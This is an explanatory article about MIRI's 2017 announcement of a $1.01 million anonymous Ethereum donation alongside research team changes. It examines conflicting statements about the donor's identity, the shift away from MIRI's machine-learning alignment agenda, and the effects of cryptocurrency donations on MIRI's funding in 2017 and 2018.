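# MIRI's July 2017 announcement of research team changes and a $1.01 million Ethereum donation

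## The $1.01 million gift and its anonymous donor

On 4 July 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe, announced a $1.01 million gift from an anonymous investor in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The money had arrived unexpectedly five weeks earlier and was the largest single donation MIRI had received. In the same blog post, MIRI reported that several researchers were joining or leaving. The donor has stayed anonymous. MIRI has since made conflicting statements about the donor, so it is unclear whether this person gave about $1 million in total or more than $16 million.

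### MIRI before the gift

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in January 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. It does research in mathematics and computer science aimed at making smarter-than-human AI systems turn out well for the world. When it opened its fundraising drive in September 2016 (MIRI, 2016), it employed seven technical researchers and had a budget of about $1.75 million for the year, up from $950,000 in 2014. It hoped to grow to 13 to 17 researchers, at a cost of $3–4 million a year.

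Those researchers split their time about equally between two programmes. The older, the Agent Foundations agenda, is mathematical and concerns how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, form beliefs and delegate tasks. The newer, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS), which MIRI announced in July 2016, concerns how to make machine-learning systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

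Most of MIRI's money came from individual donors. In 2015 it took in $960,000 from two fundraisers, $467,000 in other donations, and $167,000 in grants. For 2016 it tried a single fundraiser, from 16 September to 31 October, with a basic target of $750,000. The fundraiser was MIRI's second-biggest up to then, but it raised $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of the target. Donors made up the difference in November and December, but MIRI wrote just before Christmas that it was "still fairly funding-constrained".

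That autumn, MIRI estimated that its reserves would cover about 14 months of planned spending and that another $1 million would add about six months. It also expected only a fifth of its donations, excluding grants, to come from outside the fundraiser. That fifth would have been a little under $190,000 if the fundraiser had raised exactly $750,000.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), published about two months before the July announcement, put the organisation's 2016 income at $2.29 million, up from $1.58 million the year before. MIRI planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million in 2017, with a best guess of $2.25 million. The single fundraiser had saved less work than MIRI had hoped, because staff still had to raise money at the end of the year, and MIRI saw "a good chance" of going back to two fundraisers.

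### What a gift of cryptocurrency is worth

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and ether (ETH) is its currency. A charity that receives ether but pays its staff in dollars must sell the ether at some point, and the price can change a lot between the gift and the sale. The gift's dollar value can therefore be accurately reported as either what it was worth when it arrived or what the charity sold it for.

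MIRI has reported both the estimated value of donations and the proceeds from selling them, once in the same announcement. In *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, published in May 2021, MIRI reported that Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of Ethereum, had given it 1,050 ETH the day before. It valued the gift at $4,378,159, or roughly $4,170 per ether. If the price had dropped by a tenth before MIRI sold the ether, the gift's value would have fallen by about $438,000. For the other donation in that announcement, which is also relevant to the 2017 donor's identity, MIRI gave the amount it had made from the sale.

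MIRI had received a large cryptocurrency donation before. Around the end of 2013, Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment network and founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, donated roughly $500,000 worth of XRP, Ripple's currency. At the then-current exchange rate, it was the largest single contribution in MIRI's history, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, told CoinDesk that he had approached McCaleb only for advice on accepting XRP and learned that McCaleb was already thinking of donating some.

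XRP traded at about two cents when CoinDesk reported the gift, which would make it roughly 25 million units, more than MIRI could easily spend. MIRI converted part of it into dollars and bitcoin, sold some to supporters who wanted XRP, and kept what Muehlhauser called "a significant chunk" as an investment. The $500,000 figure was therefore the gift's value on the day it was made, and the amount MIRI eventually received depended on later sales. In its review of 2017, MIRI said this donation had supplied 33% of its contributions in 2013.

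### The announcement of July 2017

The first item in MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) reports "a surprise $1.01 million donation from an Ethereum cryptocurrency investor", received on 30 May. Three weeks after the post, MIRI again called the gift its largest to date in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

The gift was very large by MIRI's standards. It was about twice the size of either McCaleb's donation or the $500,000 grant MIRI received in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It was also about $420,000 more than the 251 donors to the 2016 fundraiser had given combined, and more than five times what MIRI could have expected from all donations outside a fundraiser if the 2016 drive had just met its basic target. It would cover a little over five months of MIRI's planned $2.25 million budget.

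The clearest description of the gift's form is in MIRI's review of 2017, published late in 2018. It lists "$1.01M in ETH from an anonymous donor" as the largest of the year's cryptocurrency contributions, so the investor gave ether itself rather than dollars from selling it. The review does not include the amount of ether or the date MIRI sold it, so readers cannot tell whether $1.01 million was the market value on 30 May or the proceeds of a sale.

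In the review, MIRI also counted the gift as international support, which implies that the donor was outside the United States, though MIRI named no country. MIRI attributed to the gift most of the rise in the foreign share of its funding, from 20% in 2016 to 42% in 2017. Without the gift, MIRI put the 2017 share at 25%.

Before its next fundraiser began in December 2017, MIRI had already passed its goal of $3 million. It had raised around $3.16 million that year, including the ether gift and a first payment of $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy (MIRI, 2017). Without the ether gift, the total would have been about $2.15 million. In its appeal for the fundraiser, MIRI described its reserves as much more solid than in the past. It suggested that, given its longer runway, long-time supporters might find this a better year than usual to consider other projects, but added that it knew of no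 better use for an extra dollar than MIRI itself.

When MIRI calculated how much it needed to raise, it accounted for grants it expected but not for further large surprise donations, because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". It reduced the two fundraisers that had seemed likely in the spring to one.

### Conflicting statements about the donor

In September 2018, MIRI announced that it had received $1.02 million from "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", who was based in Canada (MIRI 2018). It described this as a new donation, following the $1.01 million from an anonymous Ethereum investor in 2017. The "#2" implies that the 2017 donor was a different person.

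In May 2021, MIRI announced that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given it 3,001 MKR, the governance tokens of MakerDAO, which give their holders a vote on how the project runs. MakerDAO is a project on the Ethereum blockchain that issues a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. Under the terms of the gift, it could spend at most $2.5 million in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 only from 2025. MIRI wrote that the donation made the investor its largest supporter of all time, and that the same person had "previously donated $1.01M in ETH to MIRI in 2017".

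The list of largest contributors in the 2026 version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page contradicts this. At the top is "An anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2018 and 2021", and several places lower is "A different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2017". Both entries were already on an older version of the page, from before MIRI published its audit for 2024.

| Statement | Donors of 2017 and 2018 | Donors of 2017 and 2021 | Donors of 2018 and 2021 |
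|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, September 2018 | Different | – | – |
| MIRI, May 2021 | – | Same | – |
| MIRI, list of contributors, 2026 | Different | Different | Same |

These claims cannot all be true. According to the 2021 announcement, the person who gave the MKR tokens that year had also given the ether in 2017, but the list shows two different donors. The 2018 statement is consistent with either account. If the announcement is right, the 2017 investor gave again in 2021, this time $15.6 million, and the Canadian investor gave only once, in 2018. If the list is right, the Canadian investor gave in both 2018 and 2021, and the 2017 investor made no other gift that MIRI lists there.

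Each version has some support. MIRI wrote the 2021 announcement when the gift was new, and the year-by-year limits on spending it suggest recent contact with the donor or the donor's representatives. The year, currency and amount in the announcement also all match the 2017 gift, whereas the 2018 amount was $1.02 million. If the announcement is wrong, its writer must have confused the two donors, not just mistyped the year. That is plausible, because two anonymous Ethereum investors had given almost identical sums about a year apart.

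MIRI has revised the list, adding a new anonymous investor for 2026, but left the older attribution unchanged. This could mean that somebody checked the records after 2021 and corrected the mistake, or equally that an error got onto the page and nobody has looked at it since. Neither the announcement nor the list mentions the discrepancy.

The amounts don't settle the question either. MIRI seems to order the list by total giving, but the 2017 and 2018 gifts differ by only about $10,000, so swapping the two donors wouldn't change the order. Either way, the donor of the MKR tokens has given about $16.6 million, enough for first place above Open Philanthropy, which had given $15.9 million as of 30 April 2026 according to a separate MIRI list, *Top Contributors*. That list gives exact lifetime totals, but it includes only donors who wish to be recognised, and no anonymous investor appears on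 it.

The 2021 announcement is the more specific of the two and closer to the event, which gives it some weight, but not enough to set aside an attribution that MIRI has kept in place for years. MIRI's public statements support some confidence that the 2017 donor was an Ethereum investor outside the United States and was not the Canadian investor of 2018. It remains unclear whether the surprise gift of May 2017 was the start of the largest private support MIRI had received by 2021.

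The list of contributors includes one more anonymous Ethereum investor, again described as "different", who gave an unstated amount in 2026. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (June 2026) reported two large gifts from early that year: $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor who came forward in January, after MIRI's December fundraiser had raised $3.4 million towards a goal of $6 million. The January donor may have been the Ethereum investor, since $2.9 million would fit the entry's place in the list between Buterin, at $5.4 million in total, and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, at $1.6 million. But MIRI described the January donor only as anonymous and did not mention Ethereum or the currency of the gift, so the link is a guess.

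## Who joined, who left, and what it did to MIRI's research and spending

In its July 2017 newsletter, MIRI announced that Sam Eisenstat, Marcello Herreshoff, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had joined as full-time researchers, and that Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left. Taylor and LaVictoire had both worked on AAMLS, MIRI's machine-learning programme. During the year, MIRI cut back that programme and began hiring software engineers for new research, much of which it kept private. The Ethereum donation probably had little to do with these changes, because MIRI had already hired two of the four researchers and started looking for engineers before the money arrived.

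### The new researchers

On 31 March 2017, MIRI announced that it had hired Eisenstat and Herreshoff, both from Google, as research fellows. They would start in the first two weeks of April and were its first new research fellows since 2015, although Ryan Carey had joined as an assistant research fellow in mid-2016.

Eisenstat had studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo, done research there in mathematical logic, and then worked at Google on building deep-learning models automatically. Eisenstat's main interest was logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about which mathematical statements are true. For example, someone can know the rules of arithmetic but not yet have worked out whether a large number is prime. Standard Bayesian probability theory gives little help here because it assumes that reasoners already know everything that follows logically from their beliefs. Eisenstat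 was exploring analogies between Bayesian reasoning and the newer theories of logical uncertainty.

Herreshoff had a mathematics degree from Stanford, two honourable mentions in the prestigious Putnam mathematics competition for university students, and five years' experience as a software engineer at Google. Herreshoff was also one of MIRI's earliest collaborators and had attended its first research workshop. That collaboration included "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI", a paper on how an agent could trust a successor it builds or a modified version of itself.

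Benson-Tilsen and Demski were already working with MIRI, which had assigned both to its Agent Foundations programme in August 2016 (MIRI 2016). Benson-Tilsen had a mathematics degree from the University of Chicago, was on leave from a doctoral programme in logic at UC Berkeley, and had collaborated on "Logical Induction", a 2016 paper that gives a general method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. MIRI's *Our Team* page lists June 2017 as the month Benson-Tilsen joined but has no start date for Demski. Demski was completing a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California and wanted to fill gaps in formal theories of rationality, especially in their account of how people reason semi-formally about mathematics.

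Outside research, Matthew Graves had joined as a staff writer by February, according to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

In its review of 2017, MIRI listed Eisenstat, Demski and Benson-Tilsen among the year's hires but not Herreshoff. It introduced the list with the word "including" and did not explain the omission.

### What the two programmes studied

LaVictoire and Taylor, together with Yudkowsky and Andrew Critch, wrote *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), the paper that launched AAMLS. It describes eight research problems. Some concern how to give a learning system the right objective, and others how to stop it doing damage when the objective is slightly wrong.

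One of the eight, inductive ambiguity identification, is the problem of getting a system to detect when its training data does not settle how to classify a new case. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a parable about a neural network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The pictures of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to distinguish bright pictures from dark ones. A better classifier would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on a cloudy day, and prompt its user for help.

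An existing method called active learning partly solves this problem. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits its training data, such as "Soviet tanks appear in bright pictures" and "Soviet tanks have a certain shape". It then asks the user to label a picture on which the hypotheses disagree, such as an American tank in sunshine, and the answer rules out the brightness hypothesis. But active learning usually requires either a very simple set of possible hypotheses or new cases from a distribution the system could sample during training. The second assumption fails if the Soviets learn about the system and start disguising their tanks as American. Taylor and colleagues also wanted guarantees for situations in which a single mistake could be very harmful, so a method that is right 95% of the time would not be enough.

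Another of the eight problems, conservative concepts, is about teaching a system categories that leave out unusual cases. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a blog post introducing the programme, gives the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that can identify ambiguity would notice that it doesn't know whether cats are food and ask a human. A robot with conservative concepts would assume that cats aren't food, because a cooking robot does less harm by recognising too few foods than too many. MIRI wrote that it was still unclear how to formalise this kind of reasoning.

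Agent Foundations problems are further from any real machine, but researchers can often state them more precisely. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both inform on each other. If only one informs, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. Informing saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does, so under standard game theory both should inform, and both end up serving two years.

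Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, proposed an alternative called functional decision theory. An agent following it chooses the output of its decision procedure, taking into account every place where that procedure runs. If both prisoners follow the theory and know this about each other, they make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are one year each or two years each, so both stay silent.

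In an exchange MIRI published, an anonymous commenter suggested that game theorists would also reach the right answer to such problems if given enough detail. Soares disagreed. Game theorists assume that the players know each other to be rational, and he argued that this amounts to assuming that each player considers only what their own action causes, which leads both to inform.

Soares also acknowledged that nobody knew how to apply the idea in general. To compare the two options, a prisoner has to ask what would happen if the shared procedure gave an answer it doesn't actually give. Since the procedure's output is a mathematical fact, this is like asking what would follow if seven were even. Researchers call such questions logical counterfactuals, and both Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen worked on them. Even without a general theory, they could prove results about simple cases, whereas for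 many AAMLS problems it was unclear what mathematical statement would count as a solution.

### Why MIRI did less work on AAMLS

In its review of 2017, MIRI reported that it had reduced its focus on AAMLS. It still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It wrote that the researchers who had worked on AAMLS had left on good terms for other projects, and gave no further reason.

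The programme was already struggling before they left. Each year, MIRI rated its research progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). It classified most AAMLS work as error tolerance or value specification. For 2016, it had predicted a 3 in both areas but scored 1 and 2. In March 2017, Soares predicted a 1 in both for the coming year. The 2016 scores are weak evidence, since AAMLS had existed for only five months of that year. The forecast is stronger evidence, although Soares based it partly on how many hours researchers would spend on each area and counted only results that MIRI would make public.

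Taylor had also turned to other questions by April. With Eisenstat and the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, Taylor was studying whether certain idealised methods of reasoning could produce subagents with the wrong goals. Bensinger's *June 2017 Newsletter*, dated 16 June, lists a new forum post by Taylor about AAMLS. Progress on the programme's problems had been slow, and by then Taylor had stopped working on them.

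A change of view about the future of AI is unlikely to explain the reduction. MIRI had designed AAMLS to help most if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew out of existing machine learning. In April 2017 its senior staff reported that they thought artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like abilities) was likely to come sooner than they had previously believed, and that they gave more weight to scenarios in which it resembled the machine learning of the time. Both changes would have been reasons to do more work on AAMLS.

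The remaining explanations, the difficulty of the problems and the loss of staff, are hard to separate. LaVictoire and Taylor were two of the five people MIRI had named in August 2016 for its machine-learning work. In its July 2017 newsletter, MIRI linked a shift in its research priorities to the arrivals and departures, while in its later review it emphasised tractability.

MIRI still held a workshop on AAMLS in 2017, and by December it was placing most of the programme's problems under "robust delegation", one of the four categories Garrabrant had divided Agent Foundations into. Robust delegation is about making sure that an agent can trust another agent, such as an AI system or its own successor, to carry out a task. In its review, MIRI rated its 2017 progress in this category 4, having predicted 1, but it credited this mainly to work on the tiling problem and on Goodhart's law, the tendency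 of a measure to become less reliable once someone optimises for it.

### The first engineers

As MIRI did less work on AAMLS, it started another kind of machine-learning research. In April 2017, it said it would explore some "very preliminary" new directions and keep the work private until at least late in the year, because it was unsure whether the results might also help others build artificial general intelligence sooner, leaving less time for safety research. Keeping the work private would also spare researchers from weighing this risk for every new result.

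For its new research, MIRI was looking for software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning, and was already inviting interns to try out for these jobs. Over the summer, participants in its engineer trials trained to become research engineers, and MIRI hired one of them.

In December, MIRI announced its first round of engineering hires, including Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics and had worked in bioinformatics at UC Berkeley and for four years on Google's Knowledge Graph. Tarleton had been lead architect at Quixey, a search startup, and had taken part in MIRI's first summer fellows programme, where he studied the consequences of goals proposed for AI systems. MIRI did not say whether either was hired through the summer trials.

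Engineers were easier to recruit than the researchers MIRI had previously needed. For Agent Foundations, it had looked for people who could work very independently and who closely shared its sense of which questions mattered. An engineer could help run experiments that MIRI already wanted to do.

According to Timelines, MIRI reported in December 2020 that progress on its new research directions had been slow and that it needed to change course. The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI in June 2024 to work independently.

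### What MIRI spent in 2017

MIRI published two forecasts of its 2017 spending, an estimate near the end of the year, and a final figure.

| Date | Type of figure | Spending for 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Forecast | $2–2.2 million |
| April 2017 | Forecast | $2.1–2.5 million (best guess $2.25 million) |
| December 2017 | Year-end estimate | About $1.9 million |
| Late 2018 | Actual | Just below $2.1 million |

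Staff are MIRI's largest expense. In December, MIRI said that higher turnover among researchers had led to fewer net additions to the team than budgeted. In its later review, MIRI attributed the largest deviation from its projected spending to the departure of the AAMLS researchers.

MIRI's final spending was about 7%, or a little over $150,000, below its best guess from April. MIRI considered its projections "fairly accurate", and the total was within the range it gave in September 2016. Spending still rose by about a fifth from $1.73 million in 2016, so the departures slowed MIRI's growth but did not reverse it.

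The actual figure was also nearly $200,000 higher than MIRI had estimated with a month of the year left. The gap is slightly more than MIRI spent in an average month of 2017, and MIRI did not explain it.

### Whether the gift changed the team

MIRI did not expect the gift, which arrived on 30 May. The gift therefore cannot be the reason MIRI hired Eisenstat and Herreshoff, who started in early April, or decided to recruit engineers.

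The timing is less conclusive for Benson-Tilsen and Demski. Benson-Tilsen joined in June, within about a month of the gift, and Demski was full-time by the July newsletter, so the money could have prompted their offers or brought them forward. But both had been working with MIRI since at least August 2016. In September 2016, MIRI said that two more researchers had agreed to join in the coming months. It didn't name them, but they may have been Benson-Tilsen and Demski. In April 2017, MIRI said it had more researchers "in the pipeline".

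The gift had more time to influence the hiring of Liptrap and Tarleton, which MIRI announced six months later. MIRI wrote that its unexpected fundraising success in 2017 had boosted recruitment and given it more confidence in its plans to grow, but that success included much more than the ether gift. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) lists a $3.75 million grant awarded in October.

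There is no sign that the gift led to the departures either. Work on AAMLS was progressing slowly before MIRI received the money, and MIRI never linked the two events.

The spending figures are the best evidence of the gift's effect over the year as a whole. If the gift had allowed MIRI to hire people it could not otherwise afford, MIRI would probably have spent more than it forecast in April, before it knew about the gift. It spent less because the team grew less than planned. The gift may still have made a difference, since without it MIRI might have hired more cautiously in the second half of the year to protect its reserves, and spent even less.

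## How cryptocurrency shaped MIRI's funding in 2017 and 2018

MIRI raised $5,849,500 in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and about 42% of it came in cryptocurrency. In 2018, cryptocurrency fell to 23% of MIRI's income and the total dropped by 12%, to just over $5.1 million. Cryptocurrency made 2017 an unusual year, but MIRI's other income grew in both years. Much of that growth came from Open Philanthropy, whose three-year grant MIRI could include in its plans.

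### Where the 2017 money came from

In its review of the year, MIRI listed its four largest cryptocurrency contributions.

| Donor | Month | Currency | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | May | Ether | $1.01 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | December | Ether | $764,970 |
| Christian Calderon | December | Bitcoin | $367,575 |
| Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley | December | Bitcoin | $295,899 |

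Together, these four contributions come to about $2.44 million. Cryptocurrency made up 42% of the year's income, or about $2.46 million, so they account for nearly all of it. The anonymous investor alone gave about two-fifths. The amounts vary slightly between MIRI's pages. *Fundraising success* (2018), a MIRI blog post from January, lists Buterin's gift as $763,970, exactly $1,000 less than the other figure, so one of the two is probably a typo.

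Smith and the Crowleys are professional poker players. They had promised to match donations to MIRI and nine other organisations until the end of December, and MIRI's supporters reached the $300,000 matching limit for MIRI within two weeks. According to MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018), Calderon was a bitcoin investor, as was Marius van Voorden, who gave a further $59,251.

MIRI calculated that it would have raised about $3.4 million in 2017 without any cryptocurrency, 1.5 times its 2016 total. Open Philanthropy accounted for $750,000 of the roughly $1.1 million increase, paying MIRI $1.25 million in 2017, up from $500,000 in 2016. MIRI's other donors gave about $2.1 million in 2017, excluding cryptocurrency, compared with about $1.8 million in 2016, which possibly included some cryptocurrency. Their support therefore grew by at least about a fifth.

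### Open Philanthropy's three-year grant

In 2016, after commissioning reviews from eight academics, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its Agent Foundations agenda. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 instead.

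In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It gave two main reasons for increasing its support sooner than expected. First, a machine-learning researcher it considered outstanding had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously struggled to judge the technical quality of MIRI's research and had found nobody with similar credentials who was so enthusiastic about it. Second, it had made several other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

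After weighing its technical advisers' opinions and arguments, the funder was still "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". But it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other work on AI safety. A funder can reasonably support research for that reason even if it expects the research to fail.

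The grant was also meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend annually from 2018 to 2020, which implies an estimate of $2.5 million a year. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, because relying too heavily on one funder leaves an organisation in trouble if that funder withdraws.

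The larger grant was conditional on MIRI raising the other half, $1.25 million a year, from other donors. The ether gift in May may have helped, since it was equal to about four-fifths of one year's amount. But MIRI thanked all its past and current supporters for meeting the condition and did not single out the Ethereum investor.

In 2017, MIRI received almost twice as much from cryptocurrency donations as from Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy's grant was more useful for planning, because MIRI knew that two more payments of $1.25 million were coming and had no such assurance from its cryptocurrency donors.

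### How MIRI set its targets for December 2017

By the time MIRI launched the 2017 fundraiser on 1 December, it had passed its $3 million goal for the year, but only because of the May gift. Even without any cryptocurrency, it would have reached the goal by the end of the year.

MIRI intended the fundraiser to pay for faster growth. It wanted to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. If it succeeded, it expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It also wanted to start 2019 with enough reserves to cover 18 months of planned spending. In earlier years it had aimed for 12 months, but it thought a larger organisation needed more.

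MIRI estimated that its existing reserves and the next payment from Open Philanthropy would leave it with about nine months of runway at the start of 2019. At a budget of $3.5 million a year, it needed roughly another $2.6 million to extend that to 18 months.

MIRI did not need to raise all of this in one month. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of its appeal, MIRI (2017) expected about a third of its donations before 2019, not counting Open Philanthropy's support, to come from the current fundraiser, about a third from the next year's fundraiser, and about a third from donations outside the fundraisers. A third of $2.6 million is about $875,000, close to MIRI's middle target of $850,000.

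MIRI did not publish its full calculation, but the same method gives sensible results for all three targets. In the table below, the second column is three times the target, and the third adds the $2.6 million MIRI already expected to have. The fourth shows the annual budget that total could support for a year and a half.

| Target | Donations before 2019 | Reserves at start of 2019 | Annual budget covered | What MIRI said it could do |
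|---|---|---|---|---|
| $625,000 | $1.9 million | $4.5 million | $3.0 million | Grow as planned in 2018, then probably slow or stop |
| $850,000 | $2.6 million | $5.2 million | $3.5 million | Carry out the full two-year plan |
| $1.25 million | $3.8 million | $6.4 million | $4.3 million | Hire about twice as fast, or pay higher salaries |

The last row is somewhat too generous, because hiring faster would also have used up more of the reserves during 2018.

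MIRI's policy of not counting on windfalls made these targets easier to exceed, but counting on them would have been a worse mistake because salaries are a continuing cost. An organisation that hires people on the assumption that another $1 million gift will arrive may have to dismiss them if it doesn't.

### The result of the fundraiser

The fundraiser brought in $2,504,625, twice the highest target. MIRI reported that 66% of the money was in cryptocurrency, mainly bitcoin and ether. It counted the gifts from Buterin, Calderon and van Voorden in this share, as well as the poker players' matching money. Buterin's gift came near the very end and was MIRI's third-largest single contribution up to then, after Open Philanthropy's first payment and the May gift. MIRI gave the number of donors as 358 on the fundraiser page and 341 in its January newsletter.

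The remaining 34% comes to about $850,000, the amount MIRI had said it needed for its full two-year plan, and the cryptocurrency took MIRI well past that amount. Non-cryptocurrency donations would therefore have been enough for the ten hires, if MIRI's other assumptions held. Many of these donations came from the 42 medium-sized donors who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 each, for a total of $631,595, though some of that total may have been in cryptocurrency.

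The 66% cryptocurrency share for the fundraiser does not quite match the 42% share for the whole year. Two-thirds of the fundraiser is about $1.65 million, and adding the May gift brings the total to $2.66 million. That is about 45% of the year's income, or $200,000 more than 42% would be. MIRI did not explain the difference. It may have counted some donations begun in December and received in January in different years on the two pages, or valued some of the cryptocurrency differently.

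### What happened when prices fell

Cryptocurrency prices were much lower by the end of 2018. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that the value of its cryptocurrency donations fell by $1.2 million. The table compares the two years. The amounts for cryptocurrency and other income are approximate because they are calculated from MIRI's rounded percentages.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $5.85 million | Just over $5.1 million |
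| Cryptocurrency share | About 42% | 23% |
| Cryptocurrency | $2.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Other income | $3.4 million | $3.9 million |
| Open Philanthropy's payments | $1.25 million | $1.4 million |
| Year-end fundraiser | $2.5 million | $952,000 |
| Cryptocurrency share of fundraiser | 66% | About 6% |

MIRI's cryptocurrency income fell by more than its total income, because other income rose by about half a million dollars. The pattern is clearer in the year-end fundraisers, where cryptocurrency donations fell from about $1.65 million in 2017 to less than $60,000 in 2018, while other donations rose slightly, from about $850,000 to $895,000.

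MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) links the drop in cryptocurrency donations to lower prices. Prices were probably the main cause, but donors' choice of currency also mattered. In 2017 the poker players paid their match in bitcoin. A similar drive in 2018 matched $229,000 of donations to MIRI. That was several times the amount of cryptocurrency given in the whole fundraiser, so most of the match must have been in ordinary money.

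One of the fundraiser's matching campaigns used ether. WeTrust, a blockchain company, ran an event that divided a pool of matching money among 18 nonprofits. The method, based on a model by Glen Weyl, Zoë Hitzig and Buterin, gave heavy weight to the number of donors, so it favoured many small donations over a few large ones. The minimum donation of 0.1 ETH could receive a 450% match. MIRI came first with 64 qualifying donations totalling about 148 ETH, while the second-placed charity had 22 donations. MIRI received over 91% of the matching money, but at that autumn's prices the donations and match together were worth only slightly over $31,000.

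Almost all of MIRI's remaining cryptocurrency income in 2018 seems to have come from the Canadian Ethereum investor, who gave $1.02 million through a new fund run by Rethink Charity Forward. The fund gave Canadians a tax-advantaged way to support MIRI, which had been setting up such arrangements for foreign donors since late 2016. MIRI did not say what currency the gift was in, but it almost certainly counted the gift as cryptocurrency, because it received only about $1.2 million in cryptocurrency that year and mentioned no other large cryptocurrency gift. Other cryptocurrency gifts would then total about $150,000, or 3% of the year's income.

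MIRI was thus still exposed to the decisions of a handful of wealthy cryptocurrency holders. In 2019, MIRI thought it plausible that these donations would rise again if prices kept recovering. In June 2026, it similarly noted that such donors had historically given substantial support in boom years and that a downturn in late 2025 might have reduced their giving. Its December 2025 fundraiser was the first to raise more than the one in 2017, and nearly half of the 2025 total was a match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

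### Other grants in 2018

MIRI also received two grants in 2018 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations to support work on the long-run future. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists the larger one, paid in August, at $488,994. MIRI said this grant was mainly meant to make the organization more efficient and its staff more productive. Nick Beckstead, who was about to step down as the fund's administrator, recommended it. He had also investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI, so the two grants were not fully independent signs of confidence in the organization.

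The two grants totaled $529,000, so the smaller one was about $40,000. It was probably part of the round described in EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), in which the fund gave $95,500 to four recipients.

Open Philanthropy's $1.4 million for the year included $150,000 that MIRI could use only to help skilled people retrain for work on AI alignment. The other $1.25 million was the second payment of a three-year grant. That payment covered only a third of MIRI's 2018 spending, because MIRI had grown faster than its conservative estimate. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*).

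### How MIRI used the extra money

MIRI had expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018. By November it expected to spend about $3.5 million, the amount it had previously planned for 2019, and it ultimately spent just over $3.75 million. MIRI (2018) attributed the increase to having much more money than it had anticipated and finding more ways to use it. It called the unexpected support of 2017 a "bonus". This support included more than cryptocurrency, but the 2017 fundraiser, which exceeded its highest target by $1.25 million, would not have reached that target without cryptocurrency.

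MIRI spent the largest share of the bonus on recruitment. In 2018 it ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops where computer scientists and programmers could learn about AI risk. It spent about $170,000 on nine research interns, who stayed for an average of two and a half months. It also spent around $300,000 to secure, renovate and equip a larger office in Berkeley, and raised the salaries of some staff who had been earning well below market rates.

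MIRI was slower to turn the money into new researchers. Its review of 2018 listed three new research staff: Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had first attended one of the workshops; James Payor; and Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of the programming language Haskell. MIRI did not explain why the list left out Buck Shlegeris, a former PayPal engineer whom it had announced as a new researcher alongside Weinstein-Raun in September.

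At the end of 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff since announcing its plan to hire about ten, with a ninth due to start in February 2020. Its 2019 budget was around $6 million, well above the $3.5 million it had predicted two years earlier.

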